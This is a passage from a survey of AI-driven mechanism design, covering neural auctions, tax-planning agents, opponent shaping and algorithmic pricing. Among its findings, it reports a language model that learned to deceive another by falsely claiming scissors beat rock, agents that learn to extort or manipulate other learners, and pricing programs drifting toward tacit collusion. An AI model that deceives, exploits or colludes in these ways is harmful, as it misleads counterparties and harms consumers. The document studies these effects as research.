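Here vᵢ is the bidder's true value, vᵢ′ is a false report, v₋ᵢ is the others' values, and E is the average over values drawn from the known distribution. In an auction where the winner pays their own bid, a bidder with value 0.8 who faces a rival bid of 0.5 gains nothing by bidding 0.8 and almost 0.3 by bidding just above 0.5, so the regret in that case is 0.3. An auction with zero regret for every bidder is incentive compatible in the strong sense.

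Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of 128 sets of bidders' values.
2. For each bidder in each set, start from a false report and change it 25 times, each time in the direction that most increases that bidder's payoff. The gain from the final report is the estimate of regret.
3. Adjust both networks to reduce −revenue + Σλᵢrgtᵢ + (ρ/2)(Σrgtᵢ)².
4. After every 100 batches, increase each λᵢ by ρ times that bidder's regret.

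The third and fourth steps are the augmented Lagrangian method. Each λᵢ acts as a penalty on regret that keeps rising as long as lying is profitable, so the researchers don't have to guess the right penalty in advance. In practice, training raises revenue first and then removes regret. The second step resembles the adversarial training of image generators, with the search for lies acting as the opponent.

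Dütting and colleagues tested RegretNet on five sales to a single buyer for which economists had already proved the best revenue:

| Sale of two items to one buyer | Best possible revenue | RegretNet |
|---|---|---|
| Values from 0 to 1, buyer can use both | 0.550 | 0.554 |
| Values from 4 to 16 and from 4 to 7 | 9.781 | 9.734 |
| Values that add up to at most 1 | 0.388 | 0.392 |
| Values from 0 to 1, buyer wants only one | 0.384 | 0.384 |
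| Values from 2 to 3, buyer wants only one | 2.137 | 2.137 |

Measured regret was below 0.001 in every case, and the networks learned nearly the same allocation rules as the proven solutions. For two bidders and two items, Dütting and colleagues found that RegretNet earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the better of two earlier families of computer-designed auctions. RegretNet also produced auctions for five bidders and ten items in under 13 hours.

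### Why low measured regret is not proof

In two rows of the table, RegretNet earned more than the best truthful auction can. Dütting and colleagues attributed this to the small remaining regret. The revenue figures are for honest bidding, so the seller may not earn the stated amount if bidders find profitable lies.

The search may also miss the most profitable lie, because it climbs from a starting report and can stop at a local maximum. The regret estimate is then too low. Averaging can also hide some bidders' incentive to lie. If one bidder in a hundred can gain 0.05 by lying and the rest can gain nothing, average regret is only 0.0005.

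In *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022) trained auctions with a fixed "regret budget" and showed how much revenue depends on the regret a designer will accept. For two bidders and two items, RegretNet earned 0.889 when total regret could be 0.1% of revenue. With a budget of 0.01% it earned 0.825, less than the 0.833 from running Myerson's auction on each item. Longer searches for profitable misreports usually found more regret. In the largest case, with three bidders and ten items, RegretNet's estimated regret was 0.9 times the stricter budget after 50 search steps and 3.7 times after 1,000. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026), a regret estimate for a large auction may take hundreds of hours to settle, far longer than training the auction.

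Jiang and colleagues calculated a revenue ceiling that no truthful auction can exceed. They attached a multiplier to each constraint against lying. Any set of multipliers that satisfies a balance condition gives a valid ceiling, and they built a neural network whose outputs always satisfy it. The ceiling therefore remains valid even if the network is poorly trained, though it may be too loose. For two bidders and two items with values from 0 to 1, the ceiling is 0.892. Ivanov and colleagues' network, RegretFormer, had earned 0.908 with a measured regret of only about 0.0005, so part of its revenue must come from breaking the truthfulness condition.

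The original RegretNet figure of 0.878 is below this ceiling, so it may be achievable. With three bidders, the regret-based figure of 1.111 is also below the ceiling of 1.120, so the comparison does not establish whether that figure is achievable.

### Networks that can only produce truthful auctions

Another response is to restrict the network to rules under which no bidder can gain by lying. An affine maximiser auction does this by modifying the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. It gives each bidder a weight and each possible outcome a bonus, or "boost", and picks the outcome with the highest total of weighted values plus boost. Each bidder pays the amount by which their presence lowers this total for the others, divided by the bidder's own weight.

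For example, suppose two bidders have equal weights and the outcome "nobody gets the item" has a boost of 0.5. If the bidders' values are 0.8 and 0.3, the auction compares 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, and sells to the first bidder. Without that bidder, the best total would have been 0.5, so the price is 0.5. The boost thus reproduces Myerson's minimum price. Bidders do best by reporting their true values because the payments make each bidder's payoff rise and fall with the adjusted total, which the auction maximises as if the reports were true.

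Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson (2022), in *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions*, trained the boosts together with the outcomes on offer, which could include lotteries. Their auction earned 0.868 with two bidders and two items. With three bidders and ten items it earned 5.345, against 5.541 for RegretNet and 5.31 for separate Myerson auctions. With five bidders they could not beat the separate auctions. The learned auctions are easier to explain to bidders, however. In the two-item case, the auction used at most ten of its 4,096 possible outcomes, few enough to print on a single page. A later variant with payments that account for correlated values raises revenue while remaining truthful, according to *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (2026).

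Affine maximisers are only some of the truthful auctions, and the best auction may not be among them. Menus are more general, because any truthful auction is equivalent to offering each bidder a menu that doesn't depend on that bidder's own bid and then giving the bidder the entry that is best for them. Manelli and Vincent's rule, for example, is a menu with three priced entries and the option to buy nothing. With several bidders, the menus must also prevent two bidders from choosing the same item.

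Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024), in *GemNet*, trained networks to produce such menus, with a penalty whenever the bidders' choices clashed. A few clashes remained after training, so an optimisation program went through a grid of possible values and changed prices until each bidder preferred an entry that was still available. It left a safety margin at every grid point, wide enough to cover the values in between. Wang and colleagues proved that no clash can occur for any values, using limits on how quickly the networks' outputs can change.

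This guarantee takes a lot of computation. For two bidders and two items, a direct version would have required 10,000 programs, each taking almost three hours on average. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 3,527 programs of about a second each by keeping the choices that already worked and using a coarser grid where possible. But the number of programs still grows exponentially with the numbers of bidders and items. The largest test had eight bidders and ten items.

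The methods compare as follows for two bidders and two items, with every value equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1:

| Auction | Average revenue | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.667 | Yes |
| Separate Myerson auctions | 0.833 | Yes |
| Affine maximiser with lotteries | 0.868 | Yes |
| GemNet | 0.878 | Yes |
| RegretNet, original version | 0.878 | Nearly |
| RegretFormer | 0.908 | Nearly |
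| Ceiling for any truthful auction | 0.892 | |

GemNet earns at least as much revenue here as the original RegretNet. Jiang and colleagues put GemNet's revenue at 0.876 and conclude that this is within 1.8% of the best possible. With three bidders, the gap is at most 3.7%. Wang and colleagues also found that GemNet matched Yao's exact solution in nearly every version they tried.

### Larger bundles and related bidders

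GemNet assumes that a bidder's value for a set of items is either the sum of the separate values or the value of the best single item. This is wrong for many goods, such as a left shoe, which is worth little without the right one. With 150 items there are 2¹⁵⁰ possible bundles, too many to list. *BundleFlow* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2025) borrows a technique from image generators, which turn random noise into pictures through many small changes. Its network turns a few starting points into bundles, and each menu entry is a lottery over those bundles. For a single buyer and 50 to 150 items, the menus earned 1.11 to 2.23 times as much as simpler truthful menus. When the researchers allowed only one bundle per entry, revenue fell by as much as 52.7%. The method does not yet handle several bidders.

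Myerson's setting becomes difficult when bidders' values are related, as when two firms bid for the same oil field. His approach may then take the item away from a winner who raises their bid, which gives bidders a reason to bid low. Even finding an approximately optimal auction is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) trains very small networks to imitate this rule. Because the networks cannot copy every detail, they often smooth away the places where a higher bid loses. They are also small enough for a solver to check every possible bid. If the solver finds a violation, the researchers fix it by training on it or raising the winner's price. In the main comparison, revenue was on average 0.26% below an upper limit that even the best truthful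 auction may be unable to reach. A RegretNet variant that the researchers made truthful with the same tools was 2.7% below it.

Researchers have begun to examine the internal workings of networks without such guarantees. In *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) split the internal signals of a trained auction network into 512 features, with at most 32 active at once for any bidder and item. They then removed, halved or doubled one feature at a time and measured how revenue, payments and the gains from lying changed. Such an audit can help locate the source of a problem, but it doesn't prove that bidders can't gain by lying.

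### Simulated workers and a tax planner

An income tax is also a mechanism, because people have private abilities and the rules affect how much they work. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to train both the workers and the planner who taxes them. In its main simulation, workers with different skills collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins, all of which takes effort. The planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every tax period, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers.

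The workers learn to maximise their own payoffs under the current taxes, while the planner learns to maximise a social goal, such as equality multiplied by total income. Each change in the tax rates changes what the workers should do, which is the moving-target problem of multi-agent learning. Zheng and colleagues therefore first trained the workers without taxes, then phased the taxes in.

The planner's schedule improved the trade-off between equality and income by 16% over one based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people respond to taxes. It did so even though the workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. Suppose the rate in each period is 50% on the first 10 coins and 10% on anything above. A worker who earns 10 coins in each of two periods pays 10 in tax, while one who earns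 20 and then nothing pays only 6.

The 16% gain applies to simulated workers who learned by trial and error to maximise a payoff that the researchers wrote. In an early version of the work, from 2020, paid participants played a simplified game under the learned taxes. The trade-off was about as good as under Saez's formula, and a different measure of welfare that gives poorer people more weight was higher. But this was still a short game about virtual houses, with no careers, families or politics.

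*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the simulated workers with up to 100 language-model agents that had different backgrounds and preferences. A language-model planner proposed tax rates, revised them after seeing the results, and achieved higher simulated welfare than Saez's formula. Language models can respond to a tax for reasons a person might give, but they may not change their hours as people would, and a planner trained on unrealistic responses could choose bad taxes.

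### Rules that people vote for

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used data from people both to design a mechanism and to test it. Four players received unequal numbers of coins and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among them. Under an equal split, players got back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contributed, which made the game a social dilemma.

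The researchers recorded how people played and voted under various rules, and trained neural networks to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win the votes of these simulated players. Finally, new groups of people played under the learned rule and a rival rule, and voted between them. The learned rule won a majority against each of three standard rules: equal shares, shares proportional to the coins each player contributed, and shares proportional to the fraction of their own coins each player contributed.

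Suppose a rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins and three poor players each contribute both of their 2 coins. The pool of 11 grows to 17.6. Dividing it equally gives each player 4.4. Dividing it in proportion to the coins contributed gives the rich player 8 and each poor player 3.2. Dividing it in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that players contributed gives the rich player about 2.5 and each poor player about 5. The learned rule was closest to this last rule, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of what they had.

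The final vote is better evidence than a simulated score, because real people could reject a rule that the simulated players had favoured. But a majority vote measures popularity, and in a group with one rich player and three poorer ones it will tend to favour redistribution. Koster and colleagues acknowledged that a majority could use such a system against a minority. The players also did not choose the game, the stakes or the rival rules.

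*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies a resource that can run out. A planner hands out resources from a shared pool, and players decide how much to return, with interest, so that the pool can last. The researchers again trained the planner on imitations of people and tested it with real players. The planner gave more when the pool was full and temporarily gave less to players who had returned little. This produced a larger and more equal surplus than the comparison rules. The researchers then studied the learned policy and wrote a simpler, similar rule that they could explain to players, who preferred it to the original.

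## Teaching self-interested learners to cooperate, from 2017

A planner who sets taxes or manages a common pool has power over everyone involved. When self-driving cars from rival companies meet, there may be no such planner, and each car has learned only to increase its own reward. Since 2017, researchers have looked for ways to get such learners to cooperate. Some methods change how the agents learn, and others change the game by letting agents pay one another or sign contracts.

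### Dilemmas that take time to play out

Cooperating is a single choice in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a real dilemma such as overfishing it is a long series of actions that a player must first learn. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built two video games to study this difference in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Each player was a separate deep reinforcement learner that used a neural network to estimate how much reward each action would bring. It treated the other player as part of its environment.

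In the game Gathering, two players collect apples that grow back after a delay. Each can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a set time. Hits earn no reward, but removing the other player leaves all the apples to the shooter. After 40 million steps of training, players fired often when apples grew back slowly or removed players stayed out for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful.

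In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a set radius gets a reward, which is larger if both wolves are there. Increasing the bonus for capturing together or widening the radius led to more joint captures. Some pairs met first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

To check that these games were social dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues matched peaceful and aggressive players (or pack hunters and lone wolves) against each other and entered the average rewards in a two-by-two table. In this table, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone. The game is a social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and players have a reason to defect, which can be greed (T is greater than R), fear (P is greater than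 S) or both. The standard prisoner's dilemma, with R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0, has both.

Both video games produced payoff tables of the prisoner's dilemma type, but giving the players larger neural networks had opposite effects. It made them more aggressive in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and more cooperative in Wolfpack, where hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. This difference could not have been predicted from a payoff table, which leaves out how hard each strategy is to learn.

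In both video games, learners that discounted the future less defected more readily, whereas in the theory of repeated games such patience makes cooperation easier. In Gathering, the patient learners probably defected more because removing a rival brings a reward only later, when the shooter has the apples to itself.

### Why independent learners defect

In theory, patient players can sustain cooperation because they expect to be punished for defecting. A learner discovers this only if its partner does punish defection. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability a after the learner has cooperated, and with probability b after it has defected. With the standard payoffs, always cooperating earns the learner 3a per round in the long run, and always defecting earns 5b + (1 − b), or 1 + 4b.

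Early in training, the partner acts roughly at random, so a and b are both about 0.5. Cooperating then earns 1.5 and defecting earns 3. If the partner reciprocated, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, cooperating would earn 2.7 and defecting only 1.4. But the partner is also an independent learner and gains by defecting more after either move, so it lowers both a and b and never learns to reciprocate. Once both players defect, neither gains by switching to cooperation.

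### Looking one learning step ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a player should account for how its own strategy affects what the other player learns. Its method, LOLA, was the first example of what researchers now call opponent shaping, where "opponent" means any other player, including a possible partner.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two players' strategies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. An independent learner changes θ₁ by α∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁ and α is the learning rate. A LOLA player instead tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after the other player has taken a learning step of its own. LOLA assumes that this step is Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂), as it would be for an independent learner with learning rate η. If the step is small,

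V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The last part is the other player's step multiplied by what that step does to player 1's payoff. Player 1 can influence it, because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁. Foerster and colleagues differentiated the expression with respect to θ₁, leaving out the effect of θ₁ on ∇₂V₁, and arrived at this change in θ₁:

α∇₁V₁ + αη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

An independent learner uses only the first term. In the second term, ∇₂V₁ measures how player 1's payoff changes with player 2's strategy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how player 1's strategy changes the direction of player 2's learning.

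A small example shows what the extra term does. Player 1 again cooperates with probability a after player 2 cooperates and b after player 2 defects, while player 2 cooperates with probability y regardless of past moves. The probabilities a, b and y all start at 0.5, and η is 0.1. At this point, player 1's payoff rises by 3.5 per unit increase in y. Raising a increases player 2's incentive to cooperate by 3 per unit, and raising b reduces it by 4.

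| Player 1's strategy | Own payoff now | Through the other's learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (after cooperation) | −0.75 | 0.1 × 3.5 × 3 = +1.05 | +0.30 |
| b (after defection) | −0.75 | 0.1 × 3.5 × (−4) = −1.40 | −2.15 |

An independent learner follows the first column and reduces both probabilities. A LOLA player follows the last column, so it cooperates more after cooperation and much less after defection, which moves it toward tit for tat.

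Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that pays −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Over 50 runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA players averaged −1.06 and played tit for tat 81% of the time. When the players had to estimate their gradients from sample games, the average was −1.17. LOLA also paid for the player who adopted it:

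| | Other learns independently | Other uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner's payoff | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA player's payoff | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A more elaborate rule that assumes the other player uses LOLA did worse against LOLA than LOLA itself did. This suggested that players would not keep adding layers of anticipation, though the test covered only one such rule.

A harder test was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player pick up coins on a grid. Any coin is worth 1 point, but when a player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Independent learners took every coin they could reach. LOLA players took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they could see each other's network weights, and about 60% when they had to estimate the weights from behaviour.

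### What LOLA assumes about the other player

The drop from 80% to 60% points to a practical weakness in LOLA, which needs the other player's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. A competitor would normally keep these private. According to Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, LOLA's computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models.

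LOLA is also inconsistent when both players use it, because each wrongly assumes that the other is an independent learner. *COLA* (2022) calls such players "arrogant", because each expects to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. LOLA's extra term can also push players away from a stable point where independent learners would stay. *LOQA* (2024) describes two attempts to fix LOLA. Stable opponent shaping blends LOLA with a more cautious rule that has strong convergence guarantees, and COLA looks for a pair of learning rules in which each player's assumption about the other is correct.

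A third objection is that shaping can be unfair, because a player who can steer another's learning can also exploit that player. Suppose a shaper cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner who always cooperates gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 per round, and one who always defects gets 1, so the partner learns to cooperate. The shaper then averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. Game theorists call such a strategy extortion. The partner does better than under mutual defection, but most of the gain goes to the shaper.

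### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Extortion partly explains why LOLA players cooperate. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, studied "learning-aware" agents, which observe a long series of games while their partners learn between games. The partners' learning becomes part of the agent's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can account for it without access to the partners' internal workings.

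The learning-aware agents learned to extort independent learners. When two extortionate agents then trained against each other, both became cooperative, because each gave the other a reason to cooperate more. A mixed group of independent and learning-aware agents also reached cooperation. The independent learners made extortion more profitable than mutual defection, and the other learning-aware agents then made cooperation more profitable than extortion. A group made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, since none could watch another learn.

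Meulemans and colleagues used this to explain LOLA. A LOLA player simulates an independent learner that starts from the other player's current strategy. If it simulates only a step or two, the simulated learner stays close to the real player, which is also a shaper. The LOLA player then has both incentives and learns to cooperate. With 20 steps, the simulated learner moves too far from the real player, and the two players try to extort each other and do badly.

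The COALA-PG algorithm corrects an error in how earlier methods assigned credit. Learners usually update on a batch of games played in parallel, so any one action has only a small effect on the update. But that update then changes the partner's behaviour in every game in the batch. COALA-PG counts the later rewards from all of these games, while a previous method, M-FOS, gave too much weight to the current game. With the same type of network, agents trained by COALA-PG cooperated with each other, while agents trained by M-FOS ended up defecting.

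COALA-PG also worked in a game where apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river, and players can "zap" each other, freezing the target for a while. Agents trained with it shared the cleaning more evenly among themselves and zapped less than agents trained by earlier methods. They left more of the cleaning to independent learners, but those learners still earned more than when playing with agents trained by the earlier methods.

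*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removed the separate class of independent learners. It trained sequence models, which predict what comes next from everything that has happened so far. Each agent played half of its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against simple strategies. Each simple strategy consisted of five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening move and one for each possible result of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had.

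The agents learned to work out a partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it. This left them open to extortion, as independent learners are, but they adapted much faster, within a single game. Changes to their weights between games then taught them to extort, and mutual extortion again gave way to cooperation. Weis and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the set-up. Agents that trained only against each other ended in mutual defection, as did agents that received a description of their partner at the start of each game, because they no longer had to adapt during play. The experiments used small models and only the prisoner's dilemma, so it is still a conjecture that large language models trained on varied tasks will come to cooperate in the same way.

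In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a neural network discover the learning rule. The resulting rule, DUOS, uses only the agent's own payoffs and what happened in its games. After 50 matches against an independent learner, the DUOS agent cooperated in 16.4% of rounds and the learner in 92.9%. When the researchers replayed the matches with the agent using its final strategy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The learner's cooperation was therefore a response to how the agent's strategy changed over time.

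This goes further than ordinary extortion. At those rates the partner could not have earned more than about 0.63 per round, while always defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1. The DUOS agent exploited the way its partner learned, and a partner that understood the game would not have played this way.

Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds, which is less surprising given that each copy received the average of the two payoffs during training. DUOS had the highest average score in a tournament over five games, but in the Coin Game it learned an ordinary update without shaping. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the published results of earlier methods before entering them in the tournament. They left out LOQA and advantage alignment, whose results they could not reproduce.

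### Language models that shape each other

Advantage alignment matters here because researchers have since used it to train language models. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in the same situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, A₁(t). *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaces that number with

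A₁(t) + βδA₂(t) × [δA₁(t−1) + δ²A₁(t−2) + …]

A₂ is the other player's advantage, δ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the effect. The bracket is positive if things have recently gone well for agent 1. Suppose an action lowers agent 1's score by one point and raises the other player's by two, and set βδ to 1. If the bracket is +1, the total is −1 + 2 = +1, and training makes the generous action more likely. If the bracket is −1, the total is −1 − 2 = −3, and training discourages it. The formula thus rewards reciprocity, and it needs no second derivatives. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* also proves that LOLA does this implicitly. With more than two players, the A₂ term becomes a sum over all the other players, as in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026).

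Piche and colleagues first trained several open language models with ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding each model for its own results. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models started out fairly cooperative but drifted into greedy play, losing the habits they had picked up from human text and earlier training.

The researchers also designed a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for too many, they share the coins in proportion to their claims. When both tell the truth and let the winner take everything, each averages 50 per round. When both always claim everything, each averages 27.5. The table gives the results for models with 7 billion parameters:

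| Training method | Average against a copy | Average against a greedy model |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' rewards added together | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Models trained on the total reward cooperated best but were the easiest to exploit. Models trained with advantage alignment missed some of the possible gain but lost little to greedy models. When Piche and colleagues trained a new model to earn as much as it could against a fixed advantage-alignment model, the new model learned to cooperate. When the fixed opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, the new model learned to cheat. In some games it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

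The method isn't yet reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with Olmo, a different model family, ended in malformed text. Training each model also requires the other's advantage values, so the method suits one developer training both models better than it suits rivals training theirs separately.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) showed that one language model can shape another without such access. Both were copies of a 2-billion-parameter model. The ordinary learner updated its weights after every 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after 100. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of past outcomes, which let it track how the other model was changing. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners earned 1 each. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and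 its partner earned 0.10.

The same method helped both sides in the stag hunt. In this game, hunting a stag together pays best, but a player who tries it alone gets nothing, so hunting a hare is the safe choice. Two ordinary learners settled on hares in nine runs out of ten and earned 1.30 on average. With a shaper present, both hunted stags and earned 3.96. Shaping raises the shaper's own payoff, and it benefits others only in games where helping them is how the shaper gains. Strangers could therefore manipulate an agent that keeps learning from its dealings with them, although these experiments allowed only two moves and no conversation.

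### Paying others to cooperate

Another approach changes the payoffs for cooperation but keeps the learning algorithm the same. The simplest version lets agents give each other rewards as they play. This does little to make selfish agents cooperate, because a player who has already received help gains nothing by rewarding the helper.

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) has an agent learn a rule for rewarding other agents instead of deciding on each reward separately. The rule sets a reward for each of them based on what the agent observes and what the others do. The agent improves the rule by applying LOLA's idea, calculating how these rewards will change the others' learning and how that change will affect its own reward.

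Suppose Row commits to paying Column 2.5 out of its own payoff whenever Column cooperates. Cooperating now earns Column 5.5 rather than 5 if Row cooperates, and 2.5 rather than 1 if Row defects, so Column cooperates. Row's best reply is still to defect, which earns 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Both end up with 2.5, which is more than the 1 each gets from mutual defection but less than the 3 each gets from mutual cooperation.

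A mediator can bring about mutual cooperation without payments. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents decide at regular intervals whether to sign up to let a mediator act for them until the next decision. Training rewards the mediator for the total payoff of the agents that have signed up. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator should cooperate for both players if both have signed up, since that gives the highest total, 6. If only one has, it should defect for that player. When the other player has signed up, a player therefore gets 3 by signing up and at most 1 by staying out.

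### Contracts and who enforces them

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let agents propose binding contracts that move reward from one agent to another depending on what they do. Any agent can refuse, in which case the original game goes ahead. For example, a contract for the standard prisoner's dilemma might require a player who defects alone to pay 3 to the one who cooperated:

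| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Row defects | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row now gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore the dominant strategy for both players, as it would be with any payment above 2. Both have reason to sign the contract, because with it they expect to cooperate and get 3 each, with no payment made, instead of the 1 each they expect without it.

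Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version of this result for games in which every agent can see the full state. If one agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes the total payoff. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that doesn't rely on threats a player would not carry out.

The proof also shows that the proposer can take the whole gain by adding a signing fee. In the example, Row could ask for a fee of 2, which would leave Row with 5 and Column with 3 − 2 = 1, no more than Column would get by refusing. The guarantee fails under the seemingly fairer rule that both sides can make proposals, because an agent may use its own contract to steer the game into a position where it can demand more when the other's turn comes.

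Contracts can lead agents to give help that they would not give without compensation. In one of the simulations, an ambulance waits behind slower cars at a merge. Each step of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and each car's by 1, so the cars have no selfish reason to give way. The ambulance can offer to transfer reward to each car according to how far behind the ambulance it stays. In the river game, agents can transfer reward to each other for each piece of rubbish removed.

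Agents that tried to learn the game and the negotiation at the same time did poorly in the harder simulations. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore imposed random contracts for most of the training, so that agents could learn what each contract was worth, and only then taught them to propose and accept contracts. With two, four or eight agents, this produced higher total reward than selfish training or voluntary gifts in nearly every case. The exception was a two-player harvesting game with so much space that the players hardly competed. The researchers wrote the terms of each contract and let the agents choose only the amount, so the agents did not have to discover what a useful contract looks like.

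The simulation enforces these contracts by adding the payments to the agents' rewards, so agents cannot break them. Outside a simulation, a lone defector who can refuse to pay keeps its 5, and the original dilemma returns. A third party must therefore observe what each agent did and be able to collect the money. The operator of an online marketplace could do this by holding a deposit of 3 from each side until the game ends. Without an operator, one principal would have to sue the other and prove which agent had defected, which is harder for a long series of actions than for a single move. An enforcer would also have to decide which contracts to honour, since two sellers could use the same terms to keep their prices high.

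## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high, from 2020

Competition law forbids price-fixing agreements, so two sellers can't ask a court to enforce one. They can still keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement if each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion. Before 2020, many doubted that pricing programs would do this unless someone told them to. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) cites several earlier arguments that collusion cannot last without communication. Firms that cannot talk have no obvious way to settle on one of the many prices above the competitive level.

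### The Bertrand pricing game

Economists often study this problem with a game named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. In each round, firms with the same cost per unit set their prices at the same time. In the simplest version, their products are identical, so the firm with the lowest price gets every customer. Whenever the price is above cost, each firm gains by charging slightly less than the others. If the game lasts only one round, the price therefore falls to cost and no firm makes a profit.

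Now suppose that the game repeats and that all the firms charge the monopoly price, which gives them the highest total profit, π. Each firm gets π/n per round. A firm that charges slightly less takes almost all of π once, but if the others then charge no more than cost for ever, it earns nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of δ, keeping the price high is at least as good as cutting it when

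(π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, and five need at least 0.8. Collusion is harder with more firms because each firm's share of the profit shrinks, while the profit from undercutting stays the same.

Most of the experiments below use a milder version, in which the products differ a little and a price cut wins only some of the rivals' customers. The cost per unit is 1, and firm i's share of the customers is

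exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σⱼ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25))

where the 1 represents people who buy nothing. With two firms, the Nash equilibrium of a single round has both charging 1.47, which is the competitive price in this market. The monopoly price is 1.92. Each firm earns 0.223 per round at the competitive price and 0.338 at the monopoly price. If one firm cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92, the first earns 0.412. Collusion then requires a discount factor of at least (0.412 − 0.338)/(0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.39. Researchers usually set the discount factor at 0.95, so impatience is not what stands in the way.

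### Q-learning programs

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested whether programs could learn to collude on their own. They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program kept a table with an entry Q(s, p) for every possible set of prices in the last round, s, and every price it could charge next, p. The entry was its estimate of the total discounted profit that would follow. After charging p, earning a profit of π and seeing the new prices s′, the program changed the entry to

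(1 − α)Q(s, p) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the prices p′ that the program could charge next. Suppose the old entry is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the highest entry for the new prices is 6. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new entry is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 5.7) = 5.15. The programs usually charged the price with the highest entry. They sometimes tried a random price instead, but did so less and less often as training went on.

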